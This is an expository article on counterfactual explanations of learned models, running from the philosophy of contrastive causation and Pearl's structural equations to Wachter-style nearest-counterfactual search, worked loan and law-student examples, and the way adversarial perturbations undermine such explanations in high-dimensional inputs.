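# Counterfactual explanation of behaviour in high-dimensional learned systems

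## What it means to explain a model's output by a counterfactual

To explain a model's output by a counterfactual is to say what would have had to be different for the model to give another output. For example, a bank that turns down a loan on a model's advice might tell the applicant that the model would have approved her if her yearly income had been 5,000 dollars higher. This form of explanation appeals to people who work with neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on numerical parameters adjusted by training on examples. A large network has billions of parameters, and its input can be large too. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers. Nobody can tell from reading the parameters why a photograph got its label, but anyone who can run the network can alter the photograph and see whether the label changes.

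Before machine learning existed, philosophers asked what makes an "if it had been otherwise" sentence true and how such sentences explain events like fires, famines and car crashes. AI researchers adopted their answers and inherited several of their open problems.

### A question with a contrast in it

Any event has too many causes to list. In *Causal Explanation*, the philosopher David Lewis gives the example of a car crash caused by the combination of an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car. Each of these had causes of its own, and the crash's causal history also includes the availability of petrol and the birth of the driver's grandmother. On Lewis's view, to explain the crash is to give some information about this history, but this leaves open which information to give.

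Peter Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, points out that the question often settles this, because it contains a contrast. A drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than in other years. It does not explain why India had a famine when another country where the rains also failed did not. To explain that, one might cite the government's failure to store food. Lipton's rule is that an explanation of why P happened rather than Q has to name something that caused P and show that the history of not-Q contains no corresponding event. *Contrastive explanation* (Miller, 2021) builds a general account for AI systems on this rule.

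Lewis had a different rule, that an explanation of why P happened rather than Q should cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q. For example, he went to Monash University in 1979 rather than to Oxford because Monash invited him. Lipton objects that if both universities had invited him, the Monash invitation would still pass this test, since it would have caused a visit to Monash and not one to Oxford, but it would not explain his choice. Lipton argues that the explanation has to lie in a difference between the two histories. He admits that his own rule is easy to apply only when there are two actual cases to compare. When a field deflects a particle that would otherwise have flown straight, there is only one flight, and it is unclear what the "corresponding event" would be.

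In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications and brought this literature to AI. Following Lipton, he calls P the fact and Q the foil. "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason for doing either. Miller also warns that the word "counterfactual" is ambiguous. It can refer to the foil, which is an outcome that did not happen, or, as in theories of causation, to a situation in which the cause did not happen. A counterfactual explanation of a model uses both, since it supposes a different cause (a higher income) to arrive at the foil (an approval).

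David-Hillel Ruben doubts that all explanation is contrastive, according to *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), and thinks that traditional theories could deal with contrasts anyway. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller discusses, hold that a plain "why P?" often comes from curiosity and calls for an unbroken chain of causes, with no implied foil. The dispute matters little for a classifier, a model that picks one label from a fixed list, because the other labels on the list serve as foils, whereas someone has to supply a foil for a model that writes free text.

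Lipton also saw a worse difficulty. Asking what made the difference between an event and its absence means asking how things would have been earlier if something had been different later. These backward counterfactuals tend to be much vaguer than forward ones. If the match had not lit, it might have been wet, or nobody might have struck it. For a network, the question "what would the photograph have been, had the label been 'horse'?" has as many answers as there are photographs that the network labels "horse". So the explainer has to reason forward instead, choosing one change and working out what would have followed from it, and needs a rule for making that choice.

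### Nearest worlds and structural equations

In *Causation*, Lewis (1973) proposed a rule for counterfactual sentences in general, based on similarity between possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things might have been, and Lewis orders these worlds by how closely they resemble the actual one overall. The sentence "if A were so, C would be so" is true when some world with both A and C is closer to ours than any world with A but not C. It is also true by default if no possible world has A. In the loan example, we check whether the model approves the applicant in the worlds most like ours in which she earns 5,000 dollars more.

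Lewis's account depends on how possible worlds are ordered by their resemblance to ours, but he declined to define that ordering exactly. Agreement in particular facts trades off against agreement in the laws of nature, and he thought that some vagueness was both unavoidable and appropriate. Critics found cases where resemblance seems to give the wrong result. Most people accept that if Nixon had pressed the button, a nuclear war would have started. Yet a world in which somebody had disconnected the switch and nothing happened is far more like ours than a world destroyed by war. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001, revised 2024) reports that four decades of discussion have cast doubt on every simple counterfactual analysis of causation, and it lists models built from equations among the newer refinements.

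In *Structural counterfactuals*, Judea Pearl (2013) sets out the version with equations. A structural causal model has variables that it explains and background variables that it leaves unexplained, which most authors call noise. Each explained variable has one equation, which gives its value from its direct causes and the noise. The model also includes a probability distribution over the noise. Once the noise has a definite value u, the equations determine all the explained variables.

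An intervention sets a variable X to a value x. To carry it out, one strikes out the equation for X, writes X = x in its place, and leaves the other equations as they are. If M is the original model and M_x the altered one, Pearl's definition reads

Y_x(u) = Y_{M_x}(u).

The value Y would have had in situation u, had X been x, is the value of Y that solves the altered equations with the same u. This definition does not require ranking possible worlds. In Nixon's case, the intervention changes only the equation for the button, so the switch stays connected and the war starts.

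Usually we don't know u and have to infer it from what happened. Pearl's procedure for this has three steps, which can be shown with a two-variable example from *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022), with numbers added here. A doctor chooses whether a patient gets treatment A or B, and afterwards her health is better or worse. Her health depends on the treatment and on one noise variable, whether she has a condition that affects one patient in a hundred. A helps patients without the condition and harms those with it, while B does the reverse. A patient took A and got worse. What would have happened if she had taken B?

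1. Abduction: update the noise in the light of the evidence. Only patients with the condition get worse on A, so the probability that she has it rises from 1% to 100%.
2. Action: strike out the equation for the treatment and write "treatment = B".
3. Prediction: solve for health, using the updated noise. She gets better, with certainty.

The first step, abduction, makes the answer specific to this patient. Without it, we would be finding the effect of an intervention on a patient picked at random, for whom B has a 1% chance of working.

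Suppose instead that separate, independent noise governs each treatment, so that whether one works for a given patient carries no information about whether the other does. A still works for 99 patients in 100 and B for 1 in 100, so a randomised trial would produce the same figures under both models. But the answer for our patient drops from certainty to 1%. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, stresses that the answer depends on exactly how noise enters the model. Trials cannot show which model is right, as Pearl explains, because nobody can test the same patient twice, once with each treatment.

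### Why a network looks like an easy case

If a network's parameters are fixed and it makes no random choices, its output is a function of its input, y = f(x), and there is no hidden noise to infer. Lipton remarks that we would ideally compare an instance with itself under different conditions, but that we use a similar instance instead because we can observe only the actual world. Anyone with a copy of the network can make the ideal comparison by running it on both the original input x and an altered version x′, called a counterfactual input.

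This settles what the network outputs on x′, but not whether x′ was the right input to try. Shukla's (2025) thesis, *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, opens with a well-known hiring study in which university staff assessed identical applications for a laboratory manager post, some under the name John and some under the name Jennifer, and favoured John. Holding the rest of the application fixed isolates the readers' response to the name. A different question is how an applicant would have fared if everyone had treated them as a man from birth. That applicant might have had different jobs and letters of reference, so those would have to change too. Both questions are sensible, and the same choice between them arises when a network reads the application. Access to the network does not help make that choice.

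Explaining an output by a counterfactual also involves choosing a vocabulary to describe the change. A list of new pixel values describes a change to a photograph exactly, but a person can't learn anything from reading it. "No grass in the background" is easy to understand, but thousands of different altered photographs fit that description, and the network may not give them all the same label.

### Four places to make the change

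Shukla asks whether a classifier labels a photograph "cow" because of the animal's body or the grassland behind it. Suppose this classifier controls a farm gate. A camera takes a picture, a detector crops it to a box around the animal, and the gate opens if the classifier labels the crop "cow". One morning a brown cow is grazing in front of the camera, and we want to know why the classifier outputs "cow" rather than "horse".

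One can change the input. Somebody repaints every grass pixel in the cut-out as sand, leaves the cow's pixels alone, and the label becomes "horse". The label depended on the background. (A change of pixel values too slight for anyone to notice might have flipped it as well; such an altered picture is an adversarial example, and it would be a poor explanation.)

A second possibility is to change the world that produced the picture. Suppose the cow had been standing on sand. With nothing to graze on, she would have had her head up and her horns in view. Pearl's method works out this counterfactual in three steps: infer from the picture whatever does not depend on the place, such as the individual animal and the camera angle; set the place to sand; and derive the picture that would have resulted. If the classifier still outputs "cow" for that picture, with the horns visible, then the place made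 no difference to the label. *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference* (2020) describes models that learn the equations for this kind of calculation from data. The calculation changes the mechanism but keeps the noise as it was for the observed picture. The classifier contains no such equations, so somebody has to supply the knowledge of cows, sand and cameras.

An engineer who wants to know why the gate opened may prefer to change one component of the system. If the detector had drawn a tighter box, hardly any grass would have reached the classifier, the label would have been "horse", and the gate would have stayed shut. This explains the outcome in terms of the detector. In a system with backups, there may be no single change that would have altered the outcome. Finding the actual cause, the event that brought about this outcome on this occasion, then takes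 more than one such test.

The last place is among the classifier's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. A researcher runs the classifier on the repainted picture, copies some of the activations from that run into a run on the original (an interchange intervention), and checks whether the label changes. Suppose the label stays "cow" when she replaces the activations of units that respond to grass in general, but becomes "horse" when she replaces those of units that respond to an edge between brown and green. Then the label depended on the outline of the cow's legs against the ground, which the observer had been calling "grass".

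All four results can be true of the same network and photograph because they answer different questions. An explanation can mislead when the explainer doesn't say which question it answers. A farmer who is told that "without the grass it would have come out as a horse" may conclude that the gate will fail on sandy ground. In this example he would be wrong, because real cows on sand lift their heads.

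### How this differs from feature attribution

The other common way to explain a single output is feature attribution, which scores how much each feature of the input, such as a pixel, word or table column, contributed to the output. The scores are often displayed as a heat map. Miller's later paper has an image of a crow that an algorithm correctly labels "crow". A good attribution picks out the beak, feathers, wings, feet and colour. If the question was why the label is "crow" instead of "magpie", most of that is useless, because magpies have beaks and feathers too. The useful answer is that this bird lacks a magpie's white colouring. Scores also don't include replacement values, so a loan applicant can't learn from a high score for income how much more she would have to earn. A counterfactual supplies both the foil and the value, but it leaves out how much the unchanged features contributed.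 The usual test of a heat map is itself a counterfactual about the input. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes this test for language-processing models, in which the words with the highest scores are erased to see whether the model's decision changes.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg mainly warn against confusing an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, with its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. As an example of plausibility without faithfulness, they describe a model with an extra component, trained on justifications written by people, that writes a justification for each decision. The training rewards text that resembles what a person would have written, whether or not it reflects what determined the decision.

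Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that shows its users a heat map over the words of a text. The map highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking maps and distrust the others, so they perform better with the system than without it, even though every map is false by design. Better performance by users is therefore not evidence of faithfulness, and neither is agreement with human judgement. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that researchers often measure plausibility by comparing a model's highlights with highlights that people have marked. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind in a courtroom, where a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the explanation beside it for the model's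 real basis. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible, as the account of the gate in terms of brown-green edges could be, since few farmers would find it convincing.

Counterfactual explanations have the advantage that one can check their central claim by running the model. But the check may confirm a narrower claim than the one the listener takes away. "If the grass had been sand, the label would have been 'horse'" may be true of one photograph, while the listener concludes that the network generally recognises cows by grass. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts the view that an explanation's content is a set of claims about what would happen if the explained state were altered, and requires that a check be able to refute them. On this view, one must also run the model on other photographs to test the broader claim.

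The grass explanation will probably fail on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that every explanation does, because it approximates what the model does and loses information. They consider it unproductive to search for such counterexamples in one method after another, and propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. One would then ask for which models, tasks or regions of the input an explanation is faithful enough to use. The grass explanation might work well for cows with their heads down and badly for cows with their horns in view.

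## The smallest change to the input that changes the output

There are too many altered inputs to try them all, and most of those that change a model's output do not explain it. For example, replacing a photograph of a cow with one of a teapot would change the label "cow", but would not show what in the original photograph led to that label. The usual rule, a version of Lewis's, is to choose the altered input nearest to the original that changes the output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) turned this rule into a calculation that works for most trained models.

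Wachter and colleagues were responding to a disagreement among lawyers over whether the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people rights over automated decisions about them, includes a right to an explanation. They thought it contained no such binding right, but proposed that institutions explain their decisions anyway. In their view, an explanation should help a person understand the decision, give her grounds to contest it, and tell her what to change to get a better result next time. They argued that none of this requires showing her how the model works internally. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025), the EU Court of Justice found that there is a right to an explanation. It added that a national court could find an explanation transparent and intelligible enough if it told a person how far a change in her data would have changed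 the result.

Wachter and colleagues define an explanation as a statement about changing certain variables while the rest stay the same. This ignores how features depend on one another in life, where a pay rise often increases savings too. They accepted this partly because they wanted people to be able to check their records for mistakes, and a mistyped income doesn't change the savings figure.

Counterfactual explanations of a model's output draw on the theory of knowledge. Suppose a woman trusts a colleague only because he is a Capricorn. "If he had not been a Capricorn, she would not have trusted him" explains her trust, although star signs have nothing to do with honesty. Similarly, a counterfactual about a bank's model describes what the score depends on, and it can be true even if the score predicts repayment poorly.

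### Searching for the nearest input

Write y′ for the output we want and d for a distance between inputs. With the model f and the original input x fixed, the counterfactual input x′ is the solution of

min over x′, max over λ:  λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The term (f(x′) − y′)² is the squared gap between the model's output and the target, and is zero only when the output equals y′. The term d(x, x′) is the distance between the original input and the new one, and λ sets the weight of the squared gap relative to that distance. Maximising over λ forces the output to equal y′, because raising λ increases the penalty for any nonzero gap without limit. The solution is therefore the input nearest to x that produces y′. In practice, one fixes λ, finds the best x′ for that value, then raises λ and repeats until the output is close enough to y′.

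To find the best x′ for a given λ, an optimiser adjusts the input while the model's parameters stay fixed, whereas in training it adjusts the parameters while the examples stay fixed. Wachter and colleagues used ADAM, a standard training algorithm that reduces the objective in small steps. Such an algorithm can stop at a local minimum that is not the lowest, so they ran it from several random starting points and kept the best result. A user can confirm that x′ is valid by running the model on it, but has no equally simple way to confirm that it is minimal, because the search may have missed the lowest point.

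### One loan, several nearest approvals

Suppose a bank approves a loan if income plus savings is at least 7, in units of $10,000. An applicant has an income of 3 and savings of 2, so she is 2 short. Let a be the amount we add to her income and b the amount we add to her savings.

Under straight-line distance, √(a² + b²), adding 2 to income alone is a move of length 2. Adding 1 to both income and savings is a move of length √2, about 1.41, and no shorter move makes up the shortfall. The bank would tell her it would have approved the loan if she had earned $10,000 more and saved $10,000 more.

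If the search uses the squared distance, which has the same nearest point, and a target of 7, the best a and b for a given λ both equal 2λ/(2λ + 1). The altered applicant's total is then 6.33 when λ = 1, 6.90 when λ = 10, and 6.99 when λ = 100. The total approaches 7 but never reaches it, so a bank that applied its rule strictly would refuse all of these applicants. Whoever runs the search has to aim slightly past the threshold, or round up the result and run the model again.

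Under summed absolute distance, |a| + |b|, every way of splitting the missing 2 between income and savings is a move of length 2, whether it adds 2 to one, 1 to each, or 0.5 to one and 1.5 to the other. On a graph of income against savings, the points at a given straight-line distance from the applicant form a circle, and the smallest circle that reaches the approval line touches it at one point. The points at a given summed distance form a diamond, and the smallest diamond that reaches the line has one whole side along it. Because all these splits tie, the search would return whichever one it reached from its random starting point.

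Wachter and colleagues recommend a weighted version of the summed distance:

d(x, x′) = Σ |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k, summed over the features k.

MAD_k is the median absolute deviation of feature k, the median distance between people's values and the median value. A change then counts as small if people commonly differ by that much. Suppose MAD is 2 for income and 1 for savings. Making up the shortfall from income now gives a distance of 1, and making it up from savings gives a distance of 2, so the nearest approval changes only income: "If your income had been $50,000, we would have approved the loan." Swapping the two deviations changes the explanation to "If your savings had been $40,000, we would have approved the loan."

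All these statements are true of the same bank and the same applicant. The explanation she gets depends on the distance as well as the model, and the distance reflects somebody's view of which changes are small. Lewis could leave his ordering of worlds vague, but a programmer has to write down a formula. The MAD weights are based on how much people differ from one another, which may have little to do with what this applicant can change. Wachter and colleagues call them a sensible first choice, to be refined for the person and the task.

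Distance can be measured with many formulas, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, reports that the choice significantly affects the results. Its list includes Mahalanobis distance, which allows for correlations between features, and Gower distance, which handles mixtures of numbers and categories. Images and graphs have their own measures. Distance also competes with other criteria. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) lists, among others, changing few features, changing only features that a person can alter, and realism. It describes choosing one method and one solution as a trade-off between conflicting aims. As a result, one input has several valid counterfactuals, sometimes from a single method, which *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) calls the "disagreement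 problem". An institution that has computed several may show the one that reflects best on it.

### Five law students

Wachter and colleagues tried three distances on a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades. The network has 941 weights but only three inputs: the student's earlier grade-point average (GPA), the score on the law school entrance exam (LSAT), and race, coded 0 for white and 1 for black. An output of 0 means an average grade. For each of five students, they asked what changes to the inputs would make the network output 0. One was a black student with a predicted grade of −0.83, well below average.

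| Distance | GPA | LSAT | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| (the student's actual data) | 2.4 | 28.5 | black |
| Squared straight-line, in raw units | 4.8 | 29.4 | white |
| Squared straight-line, scaled by each feature's spread | 2.6 | 35.7 | white |
| Summed absolute, weighted by MAD | 2.4 | 35.8 | white |

In raw units, the search doubles the student's GPA and barely changes the exam score. GPAs span a few points and exam scores span dozens, so even a huge change in GPA adds little to the distance. The same distance gave other students impossible GPAs of 8.4 and −1.6. An input can be near the original without being realistic, and this problem gets worse as the number of features grows. When the distance accounts for each feature's spread, the search mostly changes the exam score. With the weighted summed distance, it changes the exam score and race and leaves the GPA unchanged. This kind of distance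 tends to concentrate changes in a few features, and Wachter and colleagues chose it partly for that reason, since short explanations are easier to communicate.

Race was coded as 0 or 1, but the search varies every input continuously and at first returned race values of 0.3 and −1.0. Wachter and colleagues therefore ran the search twice for each student, once with race fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1, and kept the result closer to the student's original data.

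For both black students, the counterfactual then changed their race to white under all three distances. This is direct evidence that the network's output for them depends on race. The counterfactuals for the three white students did not change race, and one of these students would have been told, "If your LSAT was 34.9, you would have an average predicted score." Her explanation is correct, but it would not have shown her that the network uses race. Wachter and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from the omission, because a counterfactual shows only some of the facts that an output depends on.

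### Necessary and sufficient reasons

All the explanations so far give new values that would have changed the output. An explanation can also identify existing values that were necessary for the output. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) analyse both kinds for classifiers whose features each have finitely many values. They define nine properties one might want from an explainer, a procedure that returns explanations for any classifier and any input, and prove which of these properties an explainer can satisfy together. Their results give five kinds of counterfactual explanation.

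Their example is a classifier that decides where to take a friend, given the temperature and her favourite activity:

| | Climbing | Reading | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | beach | beach | beach |
| Mild | mountain | cinema | cinema |
| Freezing | cinema | cinema | mountain |

A necessary reason is a set of the input's values whose absence would change the decision. No trip to the beach would have happened without hot weather, so heat is a global necessary reason for the beach. The mountain has no global necessary reason, because the two inputs that lead there, a mild day with a climber and a freezing day with a skier, have no value in common. A local necessary reason has to hold only for inputs that differ from the actual one in exactly the values named. On a mild day with a climber, the mild weather is a local necessary reason for the mountain, since a climber goes elsewhere on both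 hot and freezing days. Her love of climbing is another. The two together are not a necessary reason, because changing both may give a freezing day with a skier, which also leads to the mountain.

A sufficient reason is a set of values that would change the decision. Heat is a global sufficient reason against the cinema, because the classifier never chooses the cinema on a hot day, whatever the friend likes doing. For a single input, Amgoud and Cooper require every value in the reason to differ from the input's current value, and they distinguish two kinds of reason. A sceptical sufficient reason changes the decision whatever values the other features take. A credulous one changes it if the other features stay the same. Suppose the day is freezing and the friend likes reading, so the classifier chooses the cinema. "If she had liked skiing, it would have been the mountain" is a credulous reason.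 It depends on the unstated fact that the day is freezing, since the classifier chooses the cinema for a skier on a mild day.

Amgoud and Cooper prove that nearly all published explainers, including every explainer that minimises a distance, return credulous reasons. The loan explanation "if your income had been $50,000" is credulous because it relies on the applicant's $20,000 of savings. If she gets the pay rise and spends the savings, the bank will refuse her again. An income of $70,000 would secure approval whatever she had saved, assuming savings cannot be negative. But that income is farther from her present one, so a search for the nearest approval will not return it.

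Could an explainer do better by always giving necessary reasons? Amgoud and Cooper show that it could not, by proving that no explainer meets three reasonable-looking demands for every classifier and input:

- It always returns at least one explanation.
- Each explanation names only values that the input actually has.
- Changing exactly those values, in any way whatever, changes the decision.

The reader on the freezing day is a counterexample, and one is enough to prove this. We cannot name the temperature, because she would still go to the cinema on a mild day, or her love of reading, because a climber would also go when it is freezing. Nor can we name both, because a skier would go on a mild day. The explainer then has to return nothing, mention a value she does not have, or name values that could change without changing the decision. The same theorem rules out six other combinations of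 properties.

The result concerns the worst case and doesn't show how often the problem arises. It seems to arise often for loans. Our applicant has no necessary reason for her refusal, since she would also have been refused with less income or less savings. The same is true of any refused applicant if lower figures never help under the model and each of her figures could have been lower. Amgoud and Cooper think that necessary reasons suit people better where they exist, because they are short and cover every alternative value at once. They cite findings that people prefer concise explanations, but they did not test the five kinds on users.

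### Whether an instance explains without an equation

A credulous reason is a statement about one other point in the input space. *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (White and d'Avila Garcez, 2021) calls such a statement a counterfactual instance and argues that it hardly counts as an explanation by itself.

1. The values of the input features cause the model's output, so an explanation of the output is a causal explanation.
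2. A causal explanation has to show how the effect depends on its causes, as well as naming them. This comes from the philosopher James Woodward, who requires a generalisation, in practice an equation, that is at least approximately true and correctly gives the outcome of some intervention that would change it.
3. A counterfactual instance gives the output at one other point. It leaves out which causes matter most, the shape of each one's effect and how they interact, and it may omit important causes altogether.
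4. So a satisfactory explanation needs an equation that supports the instance.

They illustrate this with Mr Jones, whose bank refuses him a loan on an income of $32,000 and tells him that $35,000 would have been enough. He cannot tell whether his income makes no difference to the model's output until it reaches exactly $35,000, or whether $34,000 would be enough if he also enrolled on an MBA. They compare this to physicists reporting what would have happened in a few other cases without ever looking for the governing equation.

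Few people would dispute premise 1 for a model whose inputs anyone can set. Premise 3 is also right, as our applicant's case shows. "If your income had been $50,000, we would have approved the loan" is true of the bank that adds income and savings, but it would also be true of a bank that ignored savings and required an income of 5, or one that multiplied the two figures and required 10. The applicant would want to know which rule her bank uses before she spent her savings.

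The dispute is therefore about premise 2. Baron (2023), in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, applies the work of Woodward and Pearl and reaches a milder verdict. Baron uses Woodward's definition of a cause but leaves aside Woodward's further demand for a generalisation. On this view, understanding why something happened requires a true belief about at least one of its causes, and it comes in degrees, from knowing one cause to knowing them all. Baron concludes that the usual kind of counterfactual explanation does give information about causes but does not reliably give all of it.

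A counterfactual can be true without describing a causal relation, so it takes some argument to show that the information is genuine. A diamond would not be hard if its molecules did not form a tight lattice, but the lattice constitutes the hardness rather than causing it. Lewis restricted his theory to exclude such cases, but it faces other counterexamples, so Baron prefers Woodward's definition. On that definition, a variable is a direct cause of an outcome if some intervention on it changes the outcome while every other variable is held fixed at some value.

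A minimal counterfactual input meets this definition, at least under a distance that adds up the changes feature by feature, as those in the loan example do. Returning one changed feature to its original value, while keeping the other changes, gives an input closer to the original. The model cannot give the new output for this closer input, since otherwise the counterfactual input would not be minimal. Changing that feature again, with everything else fixed, restores the new output, so the feature is a cause. This reasoning fails if the search stopped at an input that is not minimal, because some of its changes may not be needed for the new output.

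A counterfactual explanation does not necessarily list every cause of a decision. The MAD-weighted explanation of the loan mentions income but omits savings, although the bank treats a dollar of either the same. For a person who wants to contest a decision, an omission can matter more than what the explanation includes. Baron describes a 25-year-old, Sara, whose bank refuses her a loan and lists changes to her income, savings and age that would have reversed the decision. She can see that age played a part. If the list had omitted age, she could not have ruled it out as a factor, and would not have known whether a costly challenge was worth making. Baron proposes keeping counterfactual explanations and adding a fuller causal analysis of the model.

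Wachter and colleagues can answer the demand for an equation by pointing out that they never set out to convey the model's logic. They doubt that anyone could explain the logic of a network with more than ten million parameters to a layperson, and a person can act on "$15,000 more" without knowing that logic. White and d'Avila Garcez partly agree. They suggest that a bank's customer may need only a bar chart of the most important features and a few counterfactuals, while a data scientist may want the full equation. But Wachter and colleagues also wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, and their answer works less well for that aim than for helping people act on the decision.

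An equation also has drawbacks, as CLEAR, the method that White and d'Avila Garcez favour, shows. CLEAR makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on them, and fits a regression equation to the results, giving more weight to copies near the original. LIME, an older and better-known method, does much the same but does not produce counterfactuals. In one CLEAR report on a network trained on personal records, changing a person's marital status to "married" moved the predicted probability to 0.57, while the equation gave 0.61. The counterfactual is exact for that one altered input, while the equation approximates the model across the neighbourhood. CLEAR measures and reports the equation's error, but keeping that error small may require exponents, logistic functions and interaction terms, which would make the equation unreadable to most customers.

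### Giving several counterfactuals

A less technical remedy is to give more than one counterfactual. Wachter and colleagues recommend this, and their search can produce several, because runs from different random starting points can end at different counterfactuals. Suppose the bank tells our applicant that she would have got the loan with $20,000 more income, or $20,000 more savings, or $10,000 more of each. She can now rule out the bank that ignores savings. If she also knows that no smaller change of each kind would have been enough, she can rule out the bank that multiplies, because that bank would have required only about $13,300 more in savings. Mr Jones's bank could list the MBA as a second option. A varied set can therefore reveal causes that a single counterfactual omits and some of the ways causes combine, although many different equations will still fit a few points.

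The set has to be varied for this to work. *DCFO* (2025) presents a method for explaining why an algorithm has marked a data point as an outlier, and notes that counterfactuals very close together add nothing to the explanation. The method divides the input space into regions. After finding the nearest counterfactual, it returns to the other regions that the search explored and looks for the nearest one in each, accepting at most one per region. This guarantees variety in one sense, but someone has to choose how to divide the space, as well as which distance to use.

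The person affected could also make some of these choices. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) discusses letting people query the model repeatedly and shape the explanations to their needs, which would shift some power away from the institution. Sara could enter her own details with a different age and see whether the output changed. With enough such queries, she would be doing by hand what CLEAR does before it fits its equation, so a set of instances and an equation differ partly in degree. But repeated access has to be weighed against privacy, and people need some idea of what evidence they are looking for. The white law student with the low exam score could have changed only the entry for race and discovered that the network used it, but nothing in her explanation would have prompted her to try.

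## Why small changes explain little when inputs have thousands of dimensions

The loan applicant's record held two numbers and each law student's held three. The same search can run on a photograph made of 150,528 numbers, but there it has three problems. Finding the nearest valid input can take too long, the nearest one is usually an adversarial example, and most points near a photograph are not pictures that any camera would take. Fixing one of these problems can make another worse.

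### The cost of finding the nearest input

A search that moves in small steps may stop before it reaches the nearest valid input. Mapping the whole input space in advance is one way to avoid this. In *A Step towards Global Counterfactual Explanations*, Becker, Burkart and colleagues cut the space in half along every dimension, which makes 2^D boxes for D dimensions. They run the model on ten random points in each box. If all ten get the same label, the box gets that label. Otherwise, they cut the box again, down to a fixed depth. To explain a decision, they find the box that contains the input and search outwards through its neighbours to the nearest box with a different label.

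For census records with 14 features, each cut makes 16,384 boxes, and only the coarsest of three maps took less than an hour to build. Once built, that map returned counterfactual inputs about 1,800 times faster than the search of Wachter and colleagues, but their distance from the original was 2.19 instead of 0.59. Becker and colleagues put the practical limit at about 12 to 15 dimensions. For our photograph, the number of boxes after one cut would have more than 45,000 digits.

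More efficient algorithms exist, but they probably can't avoid the problem for every model. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of its size, such as the square or the cube. A problem is NP-hard if a method that solved it this quickly would also make a large family of well-known problems tractable. Nobody has found such a method for any problem in that family, and most researchers believe none exists, an assumption written P ≠ NP.

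*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) collects proofs about how hard it is to decide whether a valid counterfactual input exists within a given distance. The problem is tractable for a single decision tree and for a perceptron, which compares a weighted sum with a threshold. It is NP-hard for ordinary neural networks and for ensembles of perceptrons or of trees. If a second network must also classify the counterfactual input as realistic, the problem becomes NP-hard even for a perceptron.

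Artelt and colleagues prove that settling for a nearly best input doesn't help in general. They score an input by its error plus its weighted distance, as Wachter and colleagues do. If P ≠ NP, no tractable method can always come within a factor K of the best possible score for networks with a single hidden layer, sums of decision trees, or models that label an input by its most similar training examples, even if K grows exponentially with the size of the model. The proofs translate a hard logic puzzle into a model, so that anyone who could quickly find a nearly best counterfactual input could also quickly solve the puzzle.

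These theorems concern yes-or-no inputs and the worst case, so they cover even models contrived to defeat a search. They do not cover continuous inputs such as pixel brightness, and they do not rule out a method that works well on most networks. Artelt and colleagues recommend looking for a good enough counterfactual in most applications rather than the best one. Where an application needs the exact nearest one, they conclude that some types of model may be unsuitable. For photographs, a gradient search usually finds a valid input nearby without much trouble, but the small change it finds explains little.

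### Many tiny changes add up

Take a simple image classifier that multiplies each of the 150,528 pixel values by a weight, adds the results, and outputs "cow" if the total is above zero. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, in steps of 1/255 in an ordinary image file. Suppose every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and we change every pixel value by one step, which nobody would notice.

If we choose the direction of each change to lower the score, raising values with negative weights and lowering the others, all the changes add up:

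150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9.

If we choose each direction by tossing a coin, most of the changes cancel, and the typical size of what remains is

√150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015.

The aligned change therefore lowers a photograph's score from 3 to −2.9, and the classifier labels it "horse", while the random change leaves the score almost unchanged. The aligned change moves the score 388 times as far, although the two altered photographs look the same. This ratio is the square root of the number of features, so it would be only 1.4 for a loan decision with two features. The large ratio for photographs also explains how a classifier can pass any number of tests with random noise of this size and still fail on a computed change.

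The rule of choosing the nearest valid input then selects the invisible change, whose straight-line length is √150,528 / 255, or about 1.5. Suppose grass fills a quarter of the photograph and repainting it as sand changes each value there by 0.3. That change has a length of about 58. Even if both changes switch the label from "cow" to "horse", the search will never return the sand, because the invisible change is nearly forty times closer.

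Summed absolute distance, which helped to keep the law students' explanations short, doesn't help much here. All our weights have the same size, so lowering the score by 5.9 requires a total change of 590 however we spread it. The search could return the invisible change, or it could move about 590 scattered pixel values across their full range, producing specks that people would see but learn nothing from.

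Most real image classifiers behave almost linearly over a small enough step, though they are not linear overall. The fast gradient sign method (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2015) exploits this. It calculates which way the output moves when each input value rises slightly, then shifts every value by the same small amount in whichever direction worsens the output. In *Counterfactual Training* (2026), Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues attacked conventionally trained networks with this method and a stronger, repeated version of it. Shifts of at most 0.1 per value reduced accuracy on some datasets almost to zero.

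### A difference in kind or in purpose

An attacker looking for an adversarial example and an explainer looking for a counterfactual input can run the same search. The attacker wants the model to make a mistake, while the explainer wants to know what the model's output depends on. Some researchers think the difference goes beyond purpose.

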